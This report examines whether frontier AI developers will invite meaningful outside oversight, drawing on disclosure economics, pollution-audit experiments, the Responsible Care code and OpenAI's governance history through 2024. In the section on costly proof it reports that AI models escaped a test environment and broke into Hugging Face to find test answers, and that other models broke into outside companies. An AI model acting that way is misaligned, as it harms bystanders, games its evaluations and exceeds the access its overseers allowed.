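# Whether frontier AI companies can be expected to invite meaningful outside oversight of their products

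## What meaningful outside oversight is, and when a company gains by inviting it

A frontier AI developer trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of the day. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a charity, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google builds Gemini at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has released several of its models for anyone to download. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. These companies mostly decide for themselves who may examine their models and what the examiners may publish.

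The examiners come from a small field. METR, a non-profit, measures how much work AI systems can do without human help. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models. SecureBio works on biological risks, including the risk that a model might help someone make a weapon. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models, some of them before release. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that most of the relevant experts still work for the developers. Both campaign for independent verification, but few people in the field would dispute this point.

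Self-regulation means rules that a company or industry writes, applies and can change itself, with no outside power to enforce them. AI developers usually regulate themselves through a safety framework, a published policy stating which model abilities trigger which precautions. Outside oversight means that people a company does not employ examine its models or conduct. One form is third-party evaluation, in which an outside body tests a model, usually for dangerous abilities or misbehaviour. Another is an audit, in which an outsider checks the company's claims and practices against a stated standard, using evidence the public cannot see. The two ideas overlap, because a developer can write outside oversight into its own rules and later remove it. Whether companies can be expected to invite scrutiny that might hurt them therefore depends a good deal on what counts as scrutiny.

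### Six tests

Outside oversight can mean a few days of access to a chat window or an inspection that can stop a release. This report uses six questions of its own to help distinguish such arrangements. Other frameworks exist, such as the AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence a review can support.

| Question | An arrangement that passes | An arrangement that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the overseer? | A public agency assigns one from a list of qualified evaluators. | The developer picks one, and can pick a milder one next year. |
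| Who pays? | All developers pay into a common pool, which pays evaluators a set fee. | The developer pays the evaluator directly and decides whether to renew. |
| What may the overseer see? | An embedded evaluator, working inside the company for weeks or months, has the models, documents and colleagues that a staff researcher has. | The evaluator gets the public model through the same interface as any customer. |
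| What may the overseer publish? | The evaluator publishes its own report, and marks each place where it removed confidential material. | The developer approves the text and may hold it back. |
| What follows from a bad finding? | The release waits until the developer has fixed the fault. | The developer thanks the evaluator and releases on schedule. |
| Can the company end the arrangement? | A law requires the audit for as long as the company offers the model. | The agreement lapses when the company stops answering emails. |

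How much each answer matters depends on the others. An evaluator with full freedom to publish but no right to future access knows that a harsh report may mean it isn't invited back. Wide access is worth less if nobody outside ever learns what the evaluator found. A company can also fail a test without acting in bad faith. It may have a sound security reason to remove a passage on how to defeat its safeguards, and it might choose a better evaluator than a public agency with no technical staff would. The tests measure how much the outcome depends on the company's goodwill.

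### The case for expecting an invitation

Economists have a well-developed argument that good firms will voluntarily open themselves to inspection. It starts from the lemons problem, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, so every product sells at the same price and makers of bad products prefer to keep it that way. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) examined what happens when a seller can choose to prove its quality.

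His example is a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see from a box's size that it holds between zero and 100 apples. They also know that the seller knows the number and cannot get away with a lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" to get a higher price. If the seller labels the box "at least six", they can conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what the seller has told them, and the seller, foreseeing this, tells them everything.

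The result does not depend on competition. Grossman's seller is a monopolist whose customers buy from it only once, which is when one would most expect concealment. Paul Milgrom reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Good News and Bad News*. When there are several firms, the best one proves its quality, the next best does the same to avoid being grouped with the rest, and this continues until only the worst has any reason to stay silent. If the AI industry worked like this, the safest developer would bring in outside evaluators to set itself apart, its rivals would have to do the same, and customers would take a refusal as a sign that a product was less safe. A law requiring disclosure would also add little if lying were already illegal.

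This is a serious argument for leaving oversight to the companies, and it depends on checkable conditions. The seller must know its product's quality and be able to prove it at almost no cost. Buyers must know what to ask about and take the lack of an answer as a bad sign.

Grossman had in mind claims that are easy to verify, such as the weight of a diamond, rather than claims like a doctor's "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," which is hard to verify because nobody has settled what "best" means. A developer's claim that its model is safe seems much closer to the doctor's. Outside evaluation can make part of that claim easier to verify, for instance by counting how often a model completed a specified set of hacking tasks, but such counts leave out much of what people mean by safety.

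Developers also do not always know the risks of their own products. Freedman and Hadfield recount that Anthropic went back through its records in July 2026, after an incident at OpenAI, and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, which nobody had noticed at the time. When a seller may not have looked for problems, its silence no longer proves that it has something to hide. Disclosure also depends on buyers' awareness. In *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014) model a single seller and show that it becomes less likely to disclose as the share of customers who have never thought about a possible harm grows. A customer who has never heard that a chatbot might assist with a pathogen will not become suspicious when a company publishes no report on that risk.

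### What happens when proof costs something

The most important condition is that proof is free, and Boyan Jovanovic dropped it in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982). If firms must pay for proof, only those above a certain quality find it worthwhile, and the rest all stay silent. A small example shows how much the result depends on the numbers.

Suppose a firm's safety, q, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The firm knows q but buyers don't, so they pay w for each unit of safety they believe the product has. The firm can prove q beyond doubt at a cost of c.

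A firm that proves its safety earns wq − c. A firm that stays silent earns what buyers think an average silent firm is worth. Suppose every firm above some threshold q\* offers proof and every firm below it does not. The silent firms then range evenly from 0 to q\*, their average is q\*/2, and buyers pay each of them wq\*/2. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

wq\* − c = wq\*/2, which gives q\* = 2c/w.

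If proof is free, the threshold is zero and Grossman's result comes back. With c = 10 the picture depends on w:

| What buyers pay per unit of safety (w) | Threshold (2c/w) | Share of firms that prove their safety | Earnings of a silent firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 20% | 10 |
| 0.1 | none within the range | 0% | 5 |

In the last row the formula gives 200, which is above the maximum safety score of 100. Even a firm that scored 100 would collect 10 from its buyers and spend all of it on proof, leaving it with nothing, when it could have stayed silent and received 5. No firm discloses once w falls to 0.2. In the middle row some fairly safe firms also stay silent, so buyers cannot tell a firm with a safety of 75 from one with a safety of 5.

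Safety can be important even when w is low, because w measures what buyers will pay, and buyers pay to avoid harm to themselves. Someone who buys a coding assistant will pay more for one that does not delete files, but has little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital's computers. When most of the harm would fall on people who are not customers, w is small however large the harm. The damage in the July 2026 incidents fell on such bystanders. In Freedman and Hadfield's account, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in search of the answers to the test, while Anthropic's models got into companies that had no part in the exercise.

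A higher cost of proof, c, raises the threshold, as a lower w does. At w = 1, raising c from 10 to 40 moves the threshold from 20 to 80. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the developer's full cost of inviting an evaluator, which includes delay and leaked secrets as well as staff time.

Nobody has measured w or c for frontier AI, so the numbers above are only an illustration. The set-up is also simplified in a way that favours the companies, because it allows only full proof or silence, whereas a real developer can choose which questions to have answered. For example, a firm that is strong on biological risk and weak on cybersecurity can invite outside experts to examine only biological risk.

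### Other reasons to open the door, or keep it shut

Investors, insurers, courts, job applicants and legislators, like customers, act on what they believe about a developer's safety, so w should include their reactions too.

Freedman and Hadfield emphasize insurance as a motive for inviting oversight. They argue that insurers currently have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risk, and that independent verification would let a market for such insurance develop. If they are right, a developer that wanted coverage would have a financial reason to submit to examination. But that market barely exists, and Freedman and Hadfield, who want Congress to license the verifiers, offer no figures on premiums.

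Liability gives a company reasons both to invite outside review and to avoid it. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, their study of American chemical makers, King and Lenox observed that a firm facing a claim for environmental damage could cite its membership of an industry code as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. An AI developer could use an outside review similarly. But if the review identifies a fault before release, a plaintiff could use the report to show that the company knew about it, whereas a company that never commissioned a review can truthfully say it did not know.

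Openness to outside oversight probably helps a developer recruit. The researchers whom developers compete for can choose their employer, and some care whether its safety claims would hold up under hostile scrutiny. No one knows how many would turn down an offer over this.

Another motive is the wish to avoid legislation. Jennifer Nash, writing on environmental codes in a volume from the US National Academies, noted that trade associations had imposed codes on their members only in industries that citizens and government saw as untrustworthy, lacking self-control or inherently unsafe. The trade magazine Chemical Processing, in a friendly account of the chemical industry's code, acknowledged that it may have started as a way to head off "an avalanche of regulation". This motive can produce real commitments, but it weakens as the threat of legislation recedes.

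Rivals also affect whether a company gains by inviting oversight. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the damage from a failure often falls on a whole industry, since the public does not distinguish carefully between its members. Each firm therefore benefits when the others behave well, but is tempted to leave the expense to them. A developer might want all frontier models to undergo outside evaluation and still prefer not to go first.

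A company has to weigh these gains against the risk to its trade secrets and the delay to its releases. An evaluator who sees enough to judge a model properly may also see training methods, unreleased systems and internal disagreements that a competitor would pay to learn about, and each additional person with access increases the risk that the model leaks. Testing also takes time. If a rival is about to release, a three-week delay can cost more than the evaluator's fee, and an evaluator who finds a problem may cause a longer delay.

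Most of the reasons for inviting oversight reward a company for appearing well overseen, which complicates weighing them against the reasons not to. A judge or job applicant who cannot assess the depth of a review will give a shallow one nearly as much credit as a thorough one, and the shallow one carries less risk of leaks and finishes sooner. Older industries offer some evidence on whether companies take advantage of this.

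### Who picks and pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, set up third-party pollution audits. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and filed a report with the plant and the state regulator. To guard against conflicts of interest, the court required audit teams to have technical qualifications and be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and let the regulator strike off auditors for false reports. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors.

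In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They studied all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely auditors' readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

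The researchers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors, and found the old system largely corrupt. For particulate matter, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the repeat readings found 59%. Auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, but the repeat readings found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than it would have cost to take the measurements, so some auditors had evidently not taken them.

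Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms, including 15 of 34 in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more honestly at the plants where the lottery had assigned them, which largely rules out the explanation that the experiment attracted better auditors. The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, or 0.11 to 0.14 lower with the most extreme readings capped. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, which is consistent with the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

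This is strong evidence that an auditor's dependence on the client can ruin an audit, even where the written rules look respectable. It is weaker evidence on which of the six tests accounts for the result. Duflo and colleagues changed the choice of auditor, the payment, the checking and the bonus together, and say the experiment cannot separate their effects. Reported pollution rose sharply at the treated plants when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but that comparison was not randomized.

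Two features of the setting also limit what carries over to AI. First, the auditors were measuring known pollutants against a legal limit, and a second team could repeat the measurements a fortnight later. No comparable limit exists for a model's tendency to deceive. Second, no plant had volunteered for the new rules, and honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was prepared to act on them. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

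### A voluntary code without penalties: Responsible Care

The closest precedent for an industry that did volunteer is the American chemical industry after 1984, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of chemical companies in the United States fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. It had ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. The codes required programmes for reducing waste, for example, but let each company decide by how much. Members assessed their own progress once a year and submitted a form signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. A board member described the association's approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the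 time King and Lenox wrote, it had not expelled anyone for falling short.

Their study, published in the *Academy of Management Journal* in 2000, compared members of Responsible Care with non-members from 1987 to 1996. It covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They took emissions data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a register to which factories must report under federal law, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted from its size and branch of the industry.

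Members were larger and better known than other chemical firms, as one would expect of companies with a reputation to protect. They also polluted more than other firms of their size and sector, and they worked in dirtier sectors. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members. In King and Lenox's main model they improved more slowly, by a small but statistically significant margin. In a second model, which allows for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer significant, and King and Lenox do not claim that the programme did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and the cuts came faster after 1990, but the acceleration came from firms outside the programme.

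Part of this has innocent explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more scrupulously, which would have made them look dirtier than they were, and the statistical models account for only a small part of the variation in improvement. The programme also covered areas that an emissions register does not capture, such as emergency planning. Even so, the programme was then a leading example of self-regulation, and the result is discouraging for anyone who hoped that meetings, peer pressure and shared good practice could replace sanctions.

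King and Lenox's explanation is that a common code can act as a "smoke screen". Without one, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once they all sign the same code they look alike, which helps the poor performers most. This is nearly the reverse of Grossman's apple seller, because joining the programme was visible and fairly cheap but proved almost nothing about how clean a company was.

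They contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators run themselves and which, by one detailed account, did much to reduce the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of the cases. On this account, self-regulation worked better with the regulator in the background, as what Joseph Rees, the scholar who studied it, called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute also had fewer companies to keep in line, and they competed less with each other. The frontier AI industry also has few companies, but they compete very intensely.

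The industry responded to the study in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying it had replaced the old Responsible Care codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the more successful programmes often have third parties check compliance, and that effective ones draw on the threat of regulation or on pressure from campaigning groups. The industry added outside checks more than a decade after the programme began, and after researchers had shown that the earlier version was not working. That could be read as a slow success for voluntary action, but the researchers had compulsory public data on the industry, and outsiders have no equivalent for frontier AI models.

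### What auditors are paid to find

Taking the auditor's pay out of the company's hands, as the Gujarat results might suggest, could still fail, depending on how a government rewards auditors whose quality it cannot see. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) shows this with a mathematical model of an AI auditing market. The model uses no data, and it assumes that audits are compulsory, so it doesn't address whether companies would invite them.

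In the model, an auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. A high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main example, while a low-quality one never does. The investment costs 1 unit more than an ordinary auditor can earn back from clients. Companies see which kind of auditor they face and then decide how careful to be. They are tempted to be careless because an unsafe company in the main example works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and is likely to reach the market first. Many companies end up taking care only when the auditor is high-quality.

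Suppose the government pays auditors a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch. A good auditor deters its clients from unsafe practice, so it finds nothing to report and loses the 1 unit it invested in auditing well. A poor auditor breaks even. Auditors therefore stop investing, companies notice, and unsafe practice returns. Now suppose the government instead pays every auditor 1.2 units and takes the money back if the auditor misses an unsafe company, a scheme Bova et al. call "Vigilant Incentives". If companies respond to the quality of auditing as before, a good auditor gains 0.2 units and a poor one ends up with nothing, so auditors can keep investing in good auditing. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat was somewhat similar, because it paid auditors for accurate reports whether or not they found a problem.

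The scheme has limits even within its own model. If companies are reckless whatever the auditor does, the payment in the main example is too small to make investment worthwhile, and some auditors remain low-quality in any case. Larger payments attract more good auditors but also slow down companies whose products carry little risk. An earlier version, *Both eyes open* (2023), therefore recommends modest payments except where large harms to outsiders justify more. The government also has to track accidents to know which auditors missed one. The benefit is smaller when the model has about 10 AI companies instead of 50, and there are fewer than 10 companies at the real frontier.

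The lesson for the six tests concerns payment and consequences. A public body that pays evaluators can still reward the wrong thing. When an evaluator reports no problems, the company may have behaved well because it feared being caught, or the evaluator may not have looked very hard.

### Predictions

If Grossman's mechanism is strong in AI, the developer most confident that its products are safe should invite outside oversight first, its rivals should follow within a few releases, and those that refuse should lose customers, staff or investment. If a major developer refused outside oversight for years and suffered no visible penalty, that would be strong evidence against the mechanism.

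If proving safety costs a lot compared with what buyers will pay for it, developers can be expected to invite only partial oversight. They would allow testing on subjects where they expect to do well, keep the examinations short, and give less access when a rival is close behind. They would also allow deeper testing for faults that annoy paying customers than for dangers that mostly threaten other people.

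The chemical industry's history suggests that the timing of companies' commitments can help show why they make them. Commitments that companies make to forestall legislation should be most common after accidents and while lawmakers are debating bills, and less common once the pressure eases. If a company keeps its commitments through a quiet period, or binds itself to them when nobody is threatening to regulate, that would be evidence of a stronger motive.

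Companies are also likely to give way on some of the six tests sooner than on others. Letting evaluators see more, and even publish more, earns a company public credit and leaves it in charge. It gives up far more control if it lets someone else choose the evaluator, delay a release or decide when the arrangement ends, so voluntary concessions on these points should be rare, and most change should come from law. If evaluation in frontier AI resembles the Gujarat case at all, evaluators who depend on a developer for their next engagement should report bad news more gently than those appointed by somebody else. The best check would be to compare reports from both kinds of evaluator on the same model.

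## OpenAI from charity to capped profit, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI made its most demanding promises between 2015 and 2019, when no legislature was close to regulating AI developers. That counts in its founders' favour, because a wish to head off legislation can't easily explain those promises. They also made a board responsible for keeping them, and the board's duty was to a mission rather than to investors. In November 2023 the board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

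### The founding promises and who could enforce them

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself that December as a non-profit research company that would advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish, and that it would share any patents with the world and work freely with other institutions. Altman and Elon Musk co-chaired it. They and other funders, including Amazon Web Services, pledged $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction over the next few years.

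In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity and set out its principles for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also softened the promise to publish, saying it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it released. Early in 2019, it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2.

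OpenAI's most unusual promise in the Charter was to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It worried that competing developers close to AGI might leave themselves no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. But OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough, and it left the terms to case-by-case agreements. A rival that thought it qualified had no way to hold OpenAI to the promise. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI left the promise out of the new principles it published in April 2026.

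OpenAI has reworded other commitments too. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the founding press release on the day it came out. In that copy, OpenAI wants AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but the version on OpenAI's website no longer has "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that OpenAI cut its stated mission in 2024 to one sentence that does not mention safety. The missing word in the press release may mean little, but OpenAI evidently did not need outside permission to make these changes.

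Few people could have held OpenAI to any of these promises. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in 2026 as an expert witness for Musk that a nonprofit has no owners. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he testified that the directors' duty is to the mission and that they may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing it. Day-to-day enforcement was up to the board. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, could also have gone to court, but humanity, the beneficiary, can't sue. A donor might have tried, and Musk, who had given $38 million, eventually did. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury found he had sued too late, which left open whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust.

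### How the capped-profit company worked

By 2017 the founders believed they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced one, saying that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. OpenAI had also written in its Charter that it could not influence AGI through policy and safety advocacy alone and had to be at the cutting edge itself. It is hard to accept that premise and still object to raising the money, because a charity could have bought that much computing only with extraordinarily large donations.

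The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership, and OpenAI called its form "capped-profit". It worked as follows:

1. The original nonprofit became the general partner, and its board controlled the company. Most of the staff moved to the company.
2. Investors and employees became limited partners. They signed papers accepting that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. OpenAI put this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork.
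3. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time. Directors with a stake could not vote where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission, which included every decision about payouts.
4. Each investor agreed a limit on returns in advance. For the first round the limit was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower ones later.
5. Any return above the limit went to the nonprofit.

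TechCrunch illustrated the limit with a $10 million investment. The investor would keep the first $1 billion in returns, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that.

| Return on a $10 million stake with no limit | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

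Some critics worried that OpenAI would end up no different from any other AI start-up. Alex Irpan, an AI researcher, wrote *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* in 2019 and published it a year later. He compared a hundredfold return to what people make by investing early in a very successful company (Irpan, 2020). Investors in ordinary start-ups seldom do better than that, so a cap at that level takes away very little that they would normally hope for.

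OpenAI defended the profit cap by saying that, if it built AGI, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and staff. Its 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that the cap removed the incentive to capture unlimited value and risk releasing something catastrophic in the process.

The argument holds for some decisions. Suppose the investor with the $10 million stake must choose between a careful plan certain to return $500 million and a reckless one that has a 10% chance of returning $10 billion and otherwise returns nothing. Without the limit, the reckless plan is worth $1 billion on average, twice as much as the careful one. With the limit, the reckless plan is worth 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million, so the investor should prefer the careful plan.

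Suppose instead that a thorough safety review would delay a product and reduce the stake's return from $600 million to $400 million. Both amounts are under the limit, so the investor would lose the full $200 million, as in any other company. Most decisions about outside oversight are more like this. They involve weeks of delay, the damage from an awkward finding and a competitor's release date, and they come up long before anyone has made a hundred times their money. On those decisions, the critics were right that the limit barely weakened the profit motive. It also did nothing to weaken other motives for hurrying, such as the wish to be first.

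Later investors accepted lower limits. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, each negotiated a limit separately, and Altman said in 2021 that the limit was now a single-digit multiple of the investment. At a limit of seven times, the $10 million stake would stop earning at $70 million, and the limit would affect many more decisions. Whether the limit stayed that low depended on the terms of each deal, and by far the largest deals were with Microsoft.

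### What Microsoft got for its money

Microsoft first invested in July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the hundredfold round and would become OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, saw no conflict with the founding ideals. He said OpenAI could choose whether to license a technology and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3. In 2023 it invested another $10 billion, bringing its total to $13 billion.

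The trial of Musk's lawsuit brought out a January 2023 memo, described by GeekWire, in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times the total investment. That multiple fits Altman's "single digits". But a footnote provided for an increase of 20% a year from 2025, and four such increases would roughly double the figure, to about $190 billion. If the footnote describes the limit on Microsoft's return, as seems likely, the nonprofit would have had to wait for Microsoft to receive a sum that kept growing. The limit was removed when OpenAI restructured in 2025.

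Schizer testified that in the 2023 deal the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly assessing what it received in return. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, and he assumed the facts were as they presented them. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. That is a fair answer about money, but a rich nonprofit can still have little control over a company.

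Microsoft had no formal control either. Fortune (2023) noted that OpenAI's main investors, unlike those of most private companies, had no power at board level. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, and Microsoft had taken care not to depend wholly on OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had wanted to secure access to the technology and keep building the company's own expertise. In an internal email of April 2022 he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. If OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft would be better placed than anyone to take over what remained.

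### The board dismisses Altman

In 2019 five of the eight directors came from outside the company. By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. To remove Altman, they needed a fourth vote from an insider, and Sutskever joined them.

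On 17 November OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman. It gave no public examples of what Altman had concealed or misstated.

In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that was kinder to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's (Fortune, 2024). By her account, the directors were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss him. She also said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. McCauley testified in 2026 that Altman had resisted oversight and lied, and that senior managers had brought the board their own concerns. Murati described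 him telling one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever had been weighing his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and told the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Four people who worked closely with him gave broadly similar accounts, so the complaint is hard to attribute to one director's grudge, though three of them had voted to remove him and had reason to defend that decision.

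The decision lost support over a weekend. Brockman resigned within hours, Murati moved to rehire Altman, and Sutskever said that he regretted his part (Fortune, 2023). Hundreds of employees signed an open letter calling for Altman and Brockman to return, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Nadella backed Altman publicly. He complained that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft would play a bigger part in OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). In the message announcing his return, which OpenAI published, Altman thanked Microsoft's executives because they "were ready to welcome all of us" if the effort to save the company failed.

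Employees had mixed reasons for siding with Altman. Many held stakes in the company, which would have been worth little if it collapsed. Some presumably trusted him more than directors they hardly knew, and the board had given them almost nothing to judge its case by. They had signed papers putting the Charter ahead of their financial interests, but these governed only what they could claim from OpenAI and did not stop them from leaving.

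On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat. Altman stayed off the board for the time being.

GeekWire's *New filings reveal who Microsoft favored and opposed for OpenAI's board* describes text messages from that day, which came out at the trial, in which Altman and three Microsoft executives discussed candidates for the new board. Nadella opposed two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. Altman proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. When Smith objected that Summers was too "mercurial", Altman asked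 whether they could live with it. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions. That may be true, but Altman, whom the directors had just dismissed for a lack of candour, was negotiating with OpenAI's largest investor over who would replace them.

None of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety. He said he did not think safety was the problem, and wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in the field, which had worried her.

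### What the law firm found

The new board promised an independent review. Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw it and hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of the findings.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons, and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. It also found that they had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that they had not expected to destabilize the company. The firm attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, and judged that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence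 in him and restored his seat. It also set up a whistleblower hotline and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy.

Here OpenAI invited outsiders to examine its conduct, with mixed results on the six tests. WilmerHale saw a great deal, probably more than any evaluator of OpenAI's models had seen by then. But the new directors chose the firm, OpenAI was its client, and the directors decided what to do about its findings. OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that OpenAI published only a summary of the report. Outsiders therefore cannot check the basis for the finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", a phrase that could also describe conduct that justified dismissal without requiring it.

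WilmerHale's finding on safety is compatible with the complaint Toner had made in a post that Fortune (2023) quoted. She said that the directors were not trying to slow OpenAI's work and that the issue was their "ability to effectively supervise the company". A board that can't rely on what the chief executive tells it can't know whether the products are safe, even if it has no concern about a particular product. The finding therefore doesn't show that the dispute had nothing to do with safety, though readers have often taken it that way.

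### The exchange in The Economist

In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI firms must not govern themselves. They had joined OpenAI's board hoping that its unusual structure could withstand commercial pressure, and McCauley later testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about it. Their experience convinced them that self-governance could not reliably withstand profit incentives and that governments had to regulate. They included OpenAI in this verdict, as the headline of Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) shows. They also criticized Altman personally, referring to "a toxic culture of lying".

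Shortly before their article appeared, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

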